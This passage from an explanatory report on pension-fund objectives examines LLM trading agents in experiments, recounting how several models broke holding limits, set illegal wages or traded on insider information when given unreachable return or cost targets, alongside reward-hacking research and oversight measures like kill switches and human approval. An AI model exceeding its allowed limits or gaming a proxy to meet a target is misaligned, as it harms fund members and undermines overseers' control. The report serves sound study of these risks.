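| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 0 | 12 | 7 | 82 | 25 |
| Qwen3-Max | 19 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 98 | 25 |
| GLM-5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 0 |
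| Qwen2.5-7B | 94 | 0 | 81 | 25 | 100 | 77 |

A return target alone weakened compliance with the holding limit more than an explicit request to break it did. Ling and colleagues compare this with companies where compliance with a rule gradually declines because the performance measure leaves it out. In the wage tests, by contrast, most models kept to the legal minimum until the user asked them not to. A fund could therefore miss failures if it tested its agent only with improper requests or only with ordinary tasks.

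These percentages exclude cases where the agent took no action. GLM-5 did nothing in 71 per cent of the cases where a user asked for an illegal wage. If those cases counted as following the rule, its violation rate would fall from 57 to 17 per cent.

### A bad objective or a lack of competence

With the same return target, GPT-5.4 broke the holding limit in 2 per cent of its actions and GPT-5.4-mini in 92 per cent. The smaller model may have given the target more weight, or it may have failed to work out that its trades would break the limit, in which case the problem would be competence and not a flaw in the objective.

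The calculation is easy to get wrong. Suppose a fund with 1,000 million has 180 million in one company's shares, and no holding may exceed 20 per cent of the fund. An agent that uses the fund's cash to buy another 50 million might compare only the purchase, which is 5 per cent of the fund, with the limit. But the holding would rise to 230 million, or 23 per cent. No calculation is needed when a user openly asks the agent to exceed the limit, which could explain why GPT-5.4-mini never broke it in that setting.

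Another experiment by Ling and colleagues helps to separate the explanations. Agents managed a portfolio for 30 periods, and their target rose every ten periods, except in a control group, where it stayed the same. All eight models kept to the holding limit for the first ten periods, and the control group kept to it throughout. Once no permitted trade could reach the target, GPT-5.4 broke the limit in every action. Six of the other models broke it in at least 90 per cent of their actions over the next ten periods, while Gemini-2.5-Flash broke it in only 20 per cent.

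Lack of competence is a poor explanation for GPT-5.4's breaches, since the model nearly always stayed within the limit in the separate cases. The main cause was the impossible target, which better arithmetic would not have made achievable. The cause is less clear for GPT-5.4-mini. An easy target may require only small trades that never come near the limit, so the control group may not have tested whether the smaller model could calculate its holdings correctly.

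A similar test on wages ended with a cost target of 2,200 yuan a month, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five models set illegal wages in some or all of their actions, but GPT-5.4 never did. Its training may have given more weight to the law than to a fund's own limit. However, when a user asked for illegal wages, GPT-5.4 set them in 44 per cent of its actions, so a fund can't infer a fixed order of priorities from one test.

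Other studies provide evidence of mistakes that don't depend on the target. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) had models divide a portfolio among 51 American shares in each of 40 hourly decisions. The models produced plausible reasons for buying individual companies but didn't account for how closely some of the shares moved together. A separate risk program then cut the positions back. The reasons for buying each share wouldn't reveal the added risk of holding shares that move together. For example, if a fund puts 10 per cent of its money in each of two shares with a volatility of 30 per cent, the pair adds 4.2 percentage points of volatility when the shares move independently and 5.8 points when their correlation is 0.9.

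Competence may also explain some of the results on profit mandates. When So had o4-mini reason for longer in a follow-up, the mandate's effect on dismissals fell from about 20 points to 3. This is weak evidence, with only ten trials in each group, but it suggests that some models default to a crude association between profit and inaction, which longer reasoning can correct.

The explanations call for different remedies. If an agent miscalculates, a stronger model or a conventional program that does the arithmetic may help. If the target is impossible within the rules, the fund has to say whether the target or the rules take priority and what the agent should do when it can't satisfy both. A prompt that allows the agent to report a missed target gives it an option that breaks no rule.

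### Measuring profit and rule-following separately

An agent's returns are weak evidence of whether it followed its instructions. In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models trade six cryptocurrencies and 17 American shares with imaginary money at live prices for about 30 days from 13 April 2026. Each model made a decision every four hours. One version of each agent had no special rules, while another had softer preferences and hard rules on matters such as borrowing and concentration. The second version's prompt also included the sentence "Profit is your primary mission".

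| Model | Return without the rules | Return with the rules | Decisions that met every hard rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.12% | 5.77% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45% | 5.74% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.83% | 4.42% | 61% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.46% | 3.50% | 89% |
| Grok-4.20 | −2.07% | 3.09% | 83% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same return with the rules. But at these pass rates, over about 180 rounds of decisions, DeepSeek-V3.2 would break at least one hard rule in 22 rounds and GPT-5.4 in 57. A board that saw only returns would have considered them equally good.

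Many breaches involved the limit on a single asset, particularly for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max. Zhao and colleagues found that these models often had the rule right but combined existing holdings, new orders and price changes incorrectly. This supports the competence explanation, but the study didn't test the same rules without the sentence about profit, so it can't show how much that sentence contributed. Four of the five models earned more with the rules, but one month is far too short to separate such an effect from luck.

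Some of the written preferences were also hard to satisfy together. One discouraged changing more than 10 per cent of the portfolio in a single step, while another discouraged trades smaller than 10 per cent. Moving 15 per cent of the portfolio would go against the first preference if done in one trade and the second if split into two. The prompt allowed exceptions, and the study tested how models handled conflicts, so the conflict may have been deliberate. In a real mandate it would be a specification error, and it could easily go unnoticed because each preference is sensible on its own.

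The win rate, the percentage of trades that make money, is another tempting but unreliable measure of success, because it leaves out the size of the gains and losses. An agent that makes nine gains of 1 and one loss of 15 has a win rate of 90 per cent but loses 6 overall, while an agent with four gains of 5 and six losses of 2 has a win rate of 40 per cent and earns 8.

In *Strat-LLM*, Huang and Yu (2026) argue that language models often take small profits early and hold on to large losses. They tested models on Chinese and American shares, varying how far the models could depart from set trading strategies. In one of their Chinese examples, MiniMax-M2.5 had a higher win rate than GPT-5.4 (67 per cent against 55 per cent) but a lower return (10.6 per cent against 12.3 per cent).

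Huang and Yu's full results do not support the general claim. Across the 14 combinations of model and instructions in their main comparison, win rate and total return were correlated at about 0.6 in China and 0.5 in the United States, so models that won more often usually earned more. The highest Chinese return, 13.7 per cent, came from a model with a win rate of 70 per cent. A direct test would compare the average gain with the average loss, which the main comparison does not include.

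Huang and Yu describe a live test throughout 2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, in March 2026. That model, at least, must have traded on past data, which its training might already have covered. The arithmetic of the win-rate trap is still correct, but the study is poor evidence that language models are especially prone to it.

### Artificial cases and live markets

Most of these experiments use short, invented situations. A real agent would read many documents, and colleagues might question its conclusions and catch some mistakes, but it might also spend months working toward a target that keeps rising. The experiments are therefore better for showing that an instruction can change behaviour than for predicting how often an agent will cause harm.

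The results are also sensitive to details of the set-up. One of the Bank of Italy researchers, announcing *Chat Bankman-Fried* on the online forum LessWrong, recalled earlier failed attempts to reproduce the insider-trading result of Scheurer and his co-authors, though the team eventually succeeded. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any single percentage. It is also a risk for a fund, because staff may change a prompt without realising that they have changed the agent's behaviour.

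Language models that judge other models can introduce errors. One of So's three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also among the models he tested. But a judge that was always too lenient would affect answers with and without a mandate similarly, so it would be unlikely to explain the difference between them. Two people also checked 100 of the answers, and the panel agreed with each person about which answers dismissed the risk at least as well as the two people agreed with each other. Ling and colleagues used a program to compare the trades and wages with numerical limits, so their results on holdings and minimum wages did not depend on a model judge.

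Developers have already replaced most of the tested models. Newer models may follow rules better, but the experiments give no reason to assume so. In the 30-period portfolio test, GPT-5.4 broke the holding limit in two-thirds of its actions, while the older Gemini-2.5-Flash broke it in about a fifth.

The test by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to live use, because prices were real and each decision affected the agent's later position. A separate run with more software tools exposed a problem that a short test could have missed. Gemini-3.1-Pro made a trade, but the simulated account was slow to show it, so the agent assumed the order was delayed and repeated it several times. Zhao and colleagues excluded the run because their software was at fault, but an agent at a real fund could also receive account data late.

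The orders in that test were imaginary, so they couldn't lose a client's money or move the market price. Zhao and colleagues cite other contests in live or real-time markets, including Alpha Arena, but these mainly compare trading results, so they add little evidence on whether an agent managing pension money would keep to its mandate when it fell behind its target.

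## Detecting and limiting the gap

A board that already uses a manager or a trading agent has to find out whether the target and the members' interests are coming apart. It can work through seven steps:

1. Name the interests that the target leaves out.
2. Track measures of those interests that affect nobody's pay or training.
3. Compare what the manager or developer promised with what happened.
4. Test unusual conditions.
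5. Set limits.
6. Decide who may stop the system.
7. Review the objective itself.

### Watching what the target leaves out

For each mandate, the board asks what could get much worse without making the manager's results look worse. It then pairs each answer with a measure and a level at which someone must investigate. The levels below are invented for the example pension fund.

| Omitted interest | Measure to watch | Investigate if |
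|---|---|---|
| Paying pensions on time | Cash the fund could raise within a week | It would not cover pensions due and a 2.5-point rise in bond yields |
| Security of the pensions | Funding ratio, valuing pensions at bond yields | It falls 5 points in a quarter |
| Surviving a crash | Loss on today's holdings if shares fall 40 per cent | It exceeds a quarter of the fund |
| Obeying the mandate | Share of an agent's orders that a separate program refuses | It exceeds 1 per cent |

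The board should choose these levels before it sees any results, because people can usually find a reason to accept a disappointing figure afterwards. In its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026), the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, also generally prefers thresholds set in advance.

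These measures are useful only as long as nobody optimises them. Tying a bonus to one would turn it into a target, and so can retraining a system repeatedly until it passes. Suppose a faulty system has a 10 per cent chance of passing a check by luck. If staff test 20 independent versions, all faulty, the chance that at least one passes is 88 per cent. The board therefore needs to know how many versions failed, as it does with backtests.

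### Comparing promises with results

A year of data is usually enough to check a manager's promise about risk, but not one about returns. Suppose a manager promised to beat an index by 1 percentage point a year with a tracking error of 3 points. After one year, the measured outperformance has a standard error of 3 points, so even a result 2 points behind the index is weak evidence against the manager. But a tracking error estimated from 250 daily returns has a standard error of only about 4.5 per cent of its value. If the measured tracking error is 4.5 points instead of 3, the manager is almost certainly taking more risk than promised. Trading costs and breaches of limits also show up quickly.

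A simple method already in use is a good benchmark for a new system. The FSB describes a large bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to beat the existing model. In tests, the new model didn't consistently perform better, and its training data didn't represent the data it would meet in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. The FSB adds that reviewers of an AI agent have to consider whether the steps it took were appropriate, as well as whether it reached its objective.

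### A check that a dangerous trade passes

The Basel rules test a bank's VaR model by counting breaches, the days on which the loss exceeded the reported 99 per cent VaR. A correct model should average 2.5 breaches in 250 days, and the rules allow up to four. Five or more raise the bank's capital requirement, and if there are ten or more, supervisors presume that the model is faulty.

Suppose a trader makes the earlier trade every day, with a 0.8 per cent chance each time of paying out 100. The trade's 99 per cent VaR is a gain, so every payout is a breach. The table compares this trade with an ordinary portfolio whose VaR model is exactly right.

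| Daily position | Average breaches in 250 days | Chance of four or fewer | Average loss on a breach day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed returns, standard deviation of 10 | 2.5 | 89% | 27 |
| The 0.8 per cent trade | 2 | 95% | 99 |
| The same trade at 100 times the size | 2 | 95% | 9,900 |

The dangerous trade passes more often than the ordinary portfolio, and making it larger doesn't change its chance of passing. The breach count works as its designers intended, since a model whose true breach rate is 3 per cent would pass only about 13 per cent of the time, but it doesn't measure the size of the losses.

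A reviewer can partly fix this by comparing the average loss on breach days with the VaR. For normally distributed losses, that average is only about 15 per cent above the VaR. But if a year passes with no payouts, no test based on that year's results could detect the problem, and the reviewer would have to read the contracts.

### Testing unusual conditions

A stress test usually estimates the loss from a given crisis. In a reverse stress test, analysts start with a failure and work out what would cause it, which helps when nobody knows which crisis to expect.

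The example fund must find about 60 million for its LDI holding for each percentage point that bond yields rise. If the fund can raise 80 million in a week and owes 20 million in pensions, it will run out of cash when yields rise by more than 1 point. The board can compare that limit with past rises, such as the 1.3-point rise of September 2022.

Tests of an AI agent should include a target it can't reach within the rules, since Ling and colleagues found that agents that had respected a limit broke it once their target became unreachable. The tests should also include late account data, missing prices and reworded instructions. The FSB suggests feeding extreme inputs into a system and assigning staff to try to break it. The fund should repeat these tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the software tools. The FSB's final guidance, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have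 Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), warns that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it receives new prompts or tools.

### Setting limits and deciding who may stop the system

A limit works best when the manager or agent can't reinterpret it. For example, a conventional program can check each order before it reaches the market and block any that would take a holding above 20 per cent of the fund, even if the agent tries to break the rule.

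According to the FSB, human oversight is effective only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A portfolio manager whose bonus depends on a trading system's profits has little incentive to stop it. A committee that meets monthly would be too slow to stop an order like the 2010 futures order, which took only about 20 minutes to complete.

The fund could set the software to stop trading at a limit and let any risk officer stop it without asking permission. Only someone whose pay doesn't depend on the system's results should be able to restart it. The shutdown instructions must also cover what happens to unfinished trades, such as a half-completed hedge.

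### Optimising less hard

Limits prevent only the failures that the board has thought of. To reduce the harm from other failures, the fund can optimise the proxy less strongly. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher in AI safety, proposed a method called a quantiliser. It starts from a set of ordinary choices, such as portfolios that experienced managers might pick, and ranks them by the proxy. It then picks at random from the top fraction, q, instead of taking the highest-scoring choice.

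Suppose there are 1,000 such portfolios and one has a hidden flaw that would cost the fund 500 million. In the worst case, the flaw also gives that portfolio the highest score. The table assumes normally distributed scores.

| Rule | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of the flawed portfolio, at worst | Expected loss from the flaw, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick any portfolio at random | 0 | 0.1% | 0.5 million |
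| Pick from the top 10 per cent | 1.75 | 1% | 5 million |
| Pick from the top 1 per cent | 2.65 | 10% | 50 million |
| Pick the highest score | 3.24 | 100% | 500 million |

A quantiliser's expected loss is at most 1/q times the expected loss from picking at random, whatever the flaw in the objective. In this example, picking from the top 10 per cent gives more than half the maximum score with a hundredth of the maximum risk.

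The guarantee depends on the quality of the original set. If 5 per cent of experienced managers secretly sell crash insurance, they could make up half of the top 10 per cent. The risk also builds up over repeated decisions, so a 1 per cent chance of disaster on each of 250 independent days becomes a 92 per cent chance over the year. A board may also find it hard to tell members that it chose their portfolio at random.

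The fund can instead penalise departures from a portfolio it already trusts:

maximise: forecast return − (λ/2) × variance − (κ/2) × distance from the trusted portfolio

The result depends heavily on how the fund measures distance. Take the earlier pair of equally good assets, with a correlation of 0.99 and forecast returns of 9 and 8 per cent. Suppose λ is 3 and the trusted portfolio holds half in each.

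| Distance measure | First asset | Second asset |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 467% | −367% |
| Squared tracking error, κ = 3 | 258% | −158% |
| Sum of squared changes in weights, κ = 0.05 | 60% | 40% |

Swapping one asset for a near-copy causes very little tracking error, so κ would have to be about 125 for the tracking-error penalty to produce the 60/40 split. Selling crash insurance also causes little tracking error until the crash. A penalty on changes in holdings is therefore safer when the board worries about hidden risks, but it also discourages good changes and preserves any faults in the trusted portfolio.

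### Treating the objective as uncertain

A system can also treat its objective as evidence of what the designer wanted instead of as the whole truth. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and four co-authors developed this idea in 2017 as inverse reward design. In one of their examples, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and doesn't mention lava because the test terrain has none. A robot that takes the reward literally may walk into lava when it meets some. A robot that knows the designer never considered lava can avoid it. The method uses Bayes' rule:

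P(true aim | written objective) ∝ P(written objective | true aim, conditions the designer considered) × P(true aim)

Suppose a board told its system to maximise return when the fund held only listed shares and government bonds, which it could sell within days. The board might have cared only about return, or it might also have been willing to give up 5 points of return to avoid assets it couldn't sell quickly. It would have given the same instruction in either case, so the system can't tell from the instruction which aim the board had.

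The system later has to choose between a private fund returning 9 per cent and listed shares returning 7. If it takes its objective literally, it buys the private fund. If it is unsure which of the two aims is intended and treats them as equally likely, the fund is worth 9 under one aim and 4 under the other. The average is 6.5, which is less than 7, so the system keeps the shares. Asking the board would be better still. But someone has to list the possible aims for the system, and it can't account for one that nobody thought of.

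A more recent proposal reduces the value of actions about which estimates disagree. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several separate estimates of each action's value and also collects several ratings of its reward. If the two kinds of disagreement count equally, the formula is:

adjusted value = average estimate / (1 + c × (disagreement among estimates + disagreement among raters))

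Disagreement is a standard deviation, and c sets the strength of the discount. If c is 1, a strategy with an estimated value of 8 and disagreements of 0.6 and 0.4 gets an adjusted value of 4. Another with an estimated value of 5 and two disagreements of 0.1 each gets 4.2, so the system ranks it higher.

Singha tested the method on a simulated grid in which the agent was supposed to reach a goal worth 10 but could collect misleading rewards at trap squares. On the largest grid, an ordinary deep Q-learning agent visited the traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 rounds of training, while the discounted agent visited them 274 times. Three established methods that make learning more cautious in other ways did no better than the ordinary agent.

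The average reward also fell, from 166 to 1.2. Singha attributes this to the agent avoiding the traps, which explains most of the fall. But an agent that regularly reached a goal worth 10 would probably have scored more than 1.2, so this one may have stayed safe partly by achieving little. The exact size of the effect is unclear because another comparison on a grid of the same size had 10 trap visits instead of 274. The experiment also used simulated human raters.

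The method assumes that the reward is most likely to be wrong where the estimates differ or the raters disagree. This assumption can easily fail in finance. Five models trained on data from a decade without a crash might all predict that selling crash insurance is profitable, and the formula would then barely reduce the value assigned to that strategy.

The formula can also rank options wrongly when values are negative. It scores a certain loss of 4 as −4, but if the disagreements add up to 1, it scores an expected loss of 6 as −3, so the system would prefer the larger and less certain loss. The properties Singha states for the formula assume positive values, so a fund would have to change the formula before using it on trading losses.

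### Reviewing the objective

A manager can pass every check on a target that no longer serves the members. The board can test an overall target by comparing it with a measure closer to the goal. Suppose the example fund met its return target in 24 of the last 40 quarters. Its funding ratio rose in 13 of those 24 quarters, or 54 per cent, and in 9 of the other 16, or 56 per cent. The board could then have learned almost nothing from the target about whether the pensions were becoming more secure. Forty quarters are too few to detect a small relationship, but if the target were useful, the funding ratio should have risen noticeably more often in the quarters when the fund met it.

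The board should schedule reviews in advance and hold extra ones when something important changes, such as the members' ages or the amount of risk needed to reach the target. A staff member who has just missed a target has a reason to propose a new one. The board can guard against this by writing down the reason for a change before it sees how past results would have measured up against the new target, and by reporting results against both the old and new targets for a year or two.

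### When a limit becomes the target

All these limits and measures are also proxies, and managers will move right up to them, as Caccioli and colleagues predicted for banks under the new Basel rules. How much this matters depends on what the fund limits. A manager who holds exactly the cash required to pay a year's pensions has done what the members need, but a manager can meet a VaR limit by moving losses into rarer events.

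The board can also make checks harder to anticipate. Suppose a reviewer has ten stress scenarios and picks three at random each year. A manager whose hidden risk appears in only one scenario has a 30 per cent chance of being caught in any given year and an 83 per cent chance over five years. The manager should still know the aims and hard limits in advance, because punishing someone for breaking a secret rule would be unfair and probably useless.

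### Errors of human judgement

Another objection is that people who override a system make mistakes too. They may panic in a falling market or approve whatever the computer recommends, a habit known as automation bias. Suppose 1 per cent of an agent's 10,000 orders are harmful, and a reviewer stops 80 per cent of those but also 5 per cent of the good ones. The review prevents 80 harmful orders and blocks 495 good ones, so it is worthwhile only if a harmful order costs more than about six times as much as blocking a good one.

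Reviewing everything is also expensive. If an agent places 5,000 orders a day and each takes two minutes to check, the fund needs about 21 full-time reviewers. They will probably pay less attention as the day goes on. Human approval therefore makes most sense for large, unusual or irreversible actions.

The fund can measure how well its reviewers check orders. The FSB recommends recording when people override a system, looking for patterns in those decisions and rewarding good oversight. A board could also insert some bad orders, which never reach the market, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 2 out of 20, requiring human approval provides very little protection.

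### Supervisors' proposals and the rules in force

Supervisors have started to discuss objectives directly, but most of what they have said about AI agents isn't binding. The FSB's June draft listed goal misalignment and reward hacking as reasons an agent might make bad decisions. It proposed 12 practices but stated that they were not meant to set an international standard. According to Reuters (2026), the draft called for human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size, and suggested that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees".

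The final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, is stricter about agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval, and that the FSB considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. The FSB also dropped the comparison with employees, warning instead that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This change is an improvement because the comparison might lead a manager to assume that an agent given an impossible target will report the problem.

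The Bank of England is considering the whole market as well as individual firms. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that agents responding in the same way could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drifted from their original goals or from public policy. She also thought it unrealistic for a human to approve every action.

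Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has also come to describe the risks in stronger terms. In October 2025 he told Members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, the journalist Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The statements are compatible because the first was about how firms were using AI at the time, while the second was about what agents could do.

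Later that month, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control both individual agents and groups of them.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Counting VaR breaches | In force for banks that use their own models, through national rules based on Basel |
| Ability to cancel all of a trading algorithm's open orders at once | Required of investment firms by European Union rules since 2018 |
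| Risk-based triggers for human approval of agents' actions | FSB guidance, not binding |
| A market-wide kill switch for faulty AI | Under study at the Bank of England |
| Public policy aims in agents' objective functions | Under study at the Bank of England |

Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that in January a parliamentary committee criticised the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, for a "wait-and-see approach". The two regulators agreed in April to take steps. Existing rules on trading and market abuse still apply to firms that use agents, but Breeden acknowledged that nobody wrote those rules with autonomous agents in mind.

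### Faithful agents that harm the market together

Even if every agent did exactly what its firm wanted, they could still cause a crash together. A pension fund may sensibly tell its agent to sell some shares when prices fall, to protect members from further losses. Suppose that for every 1 per cent prices fall, each fund with this rule sells enough to lower them by another 0.08 per cent, and that bad news then lowers prices by 2 per cent.

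| Funds with the same rule | Total fall in price |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 13 | Continues until the funds have sold everything or new buyers arrive |

A fund that tests the rule by itself will see a total fall of 2.2 per cent and conclude that the rule is safe. It can't discover the danger without knowing what the other funds will do, and they have good reasons to keep their strategies secret. A supervisor that collects information from all the funds could discover the danger.

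Shared technology makes such coincidences more likely. Suppose ten firms use models that each have a 2 per cent chance of wrongly recommending a sale on any given day. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least five firms sell together is less than one in a million. If all ten use the same model, they will sell together on about five trading days a year.

This kind of crowding can happen without AI. The Bank of England reported in November that many hedge funds were using borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in government bonds, and that their selling had contributed to a rise in French yields. The effects on other markets were limited, which suggests that markets can absorb some crowded selling.

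The Bank of England is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden said this work could also explore whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims. An agent's objective might, for example, include a penalty for the price falls its own selling causes. If a fund owns a tenth of the shares in a market and its selling lowers the price, the other owners bear nine-tenths of the loss, which the fund's present objective does not count.

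The trustees could not easily add such a penalty voluntarily. They owe their duty to their own members, who would lose money if their fund kept its holdings while the others sold. A rule that applied to every fund would remove that disadvantage, but supervisors would first have to decide how to measure each fund's contribution to a fall.
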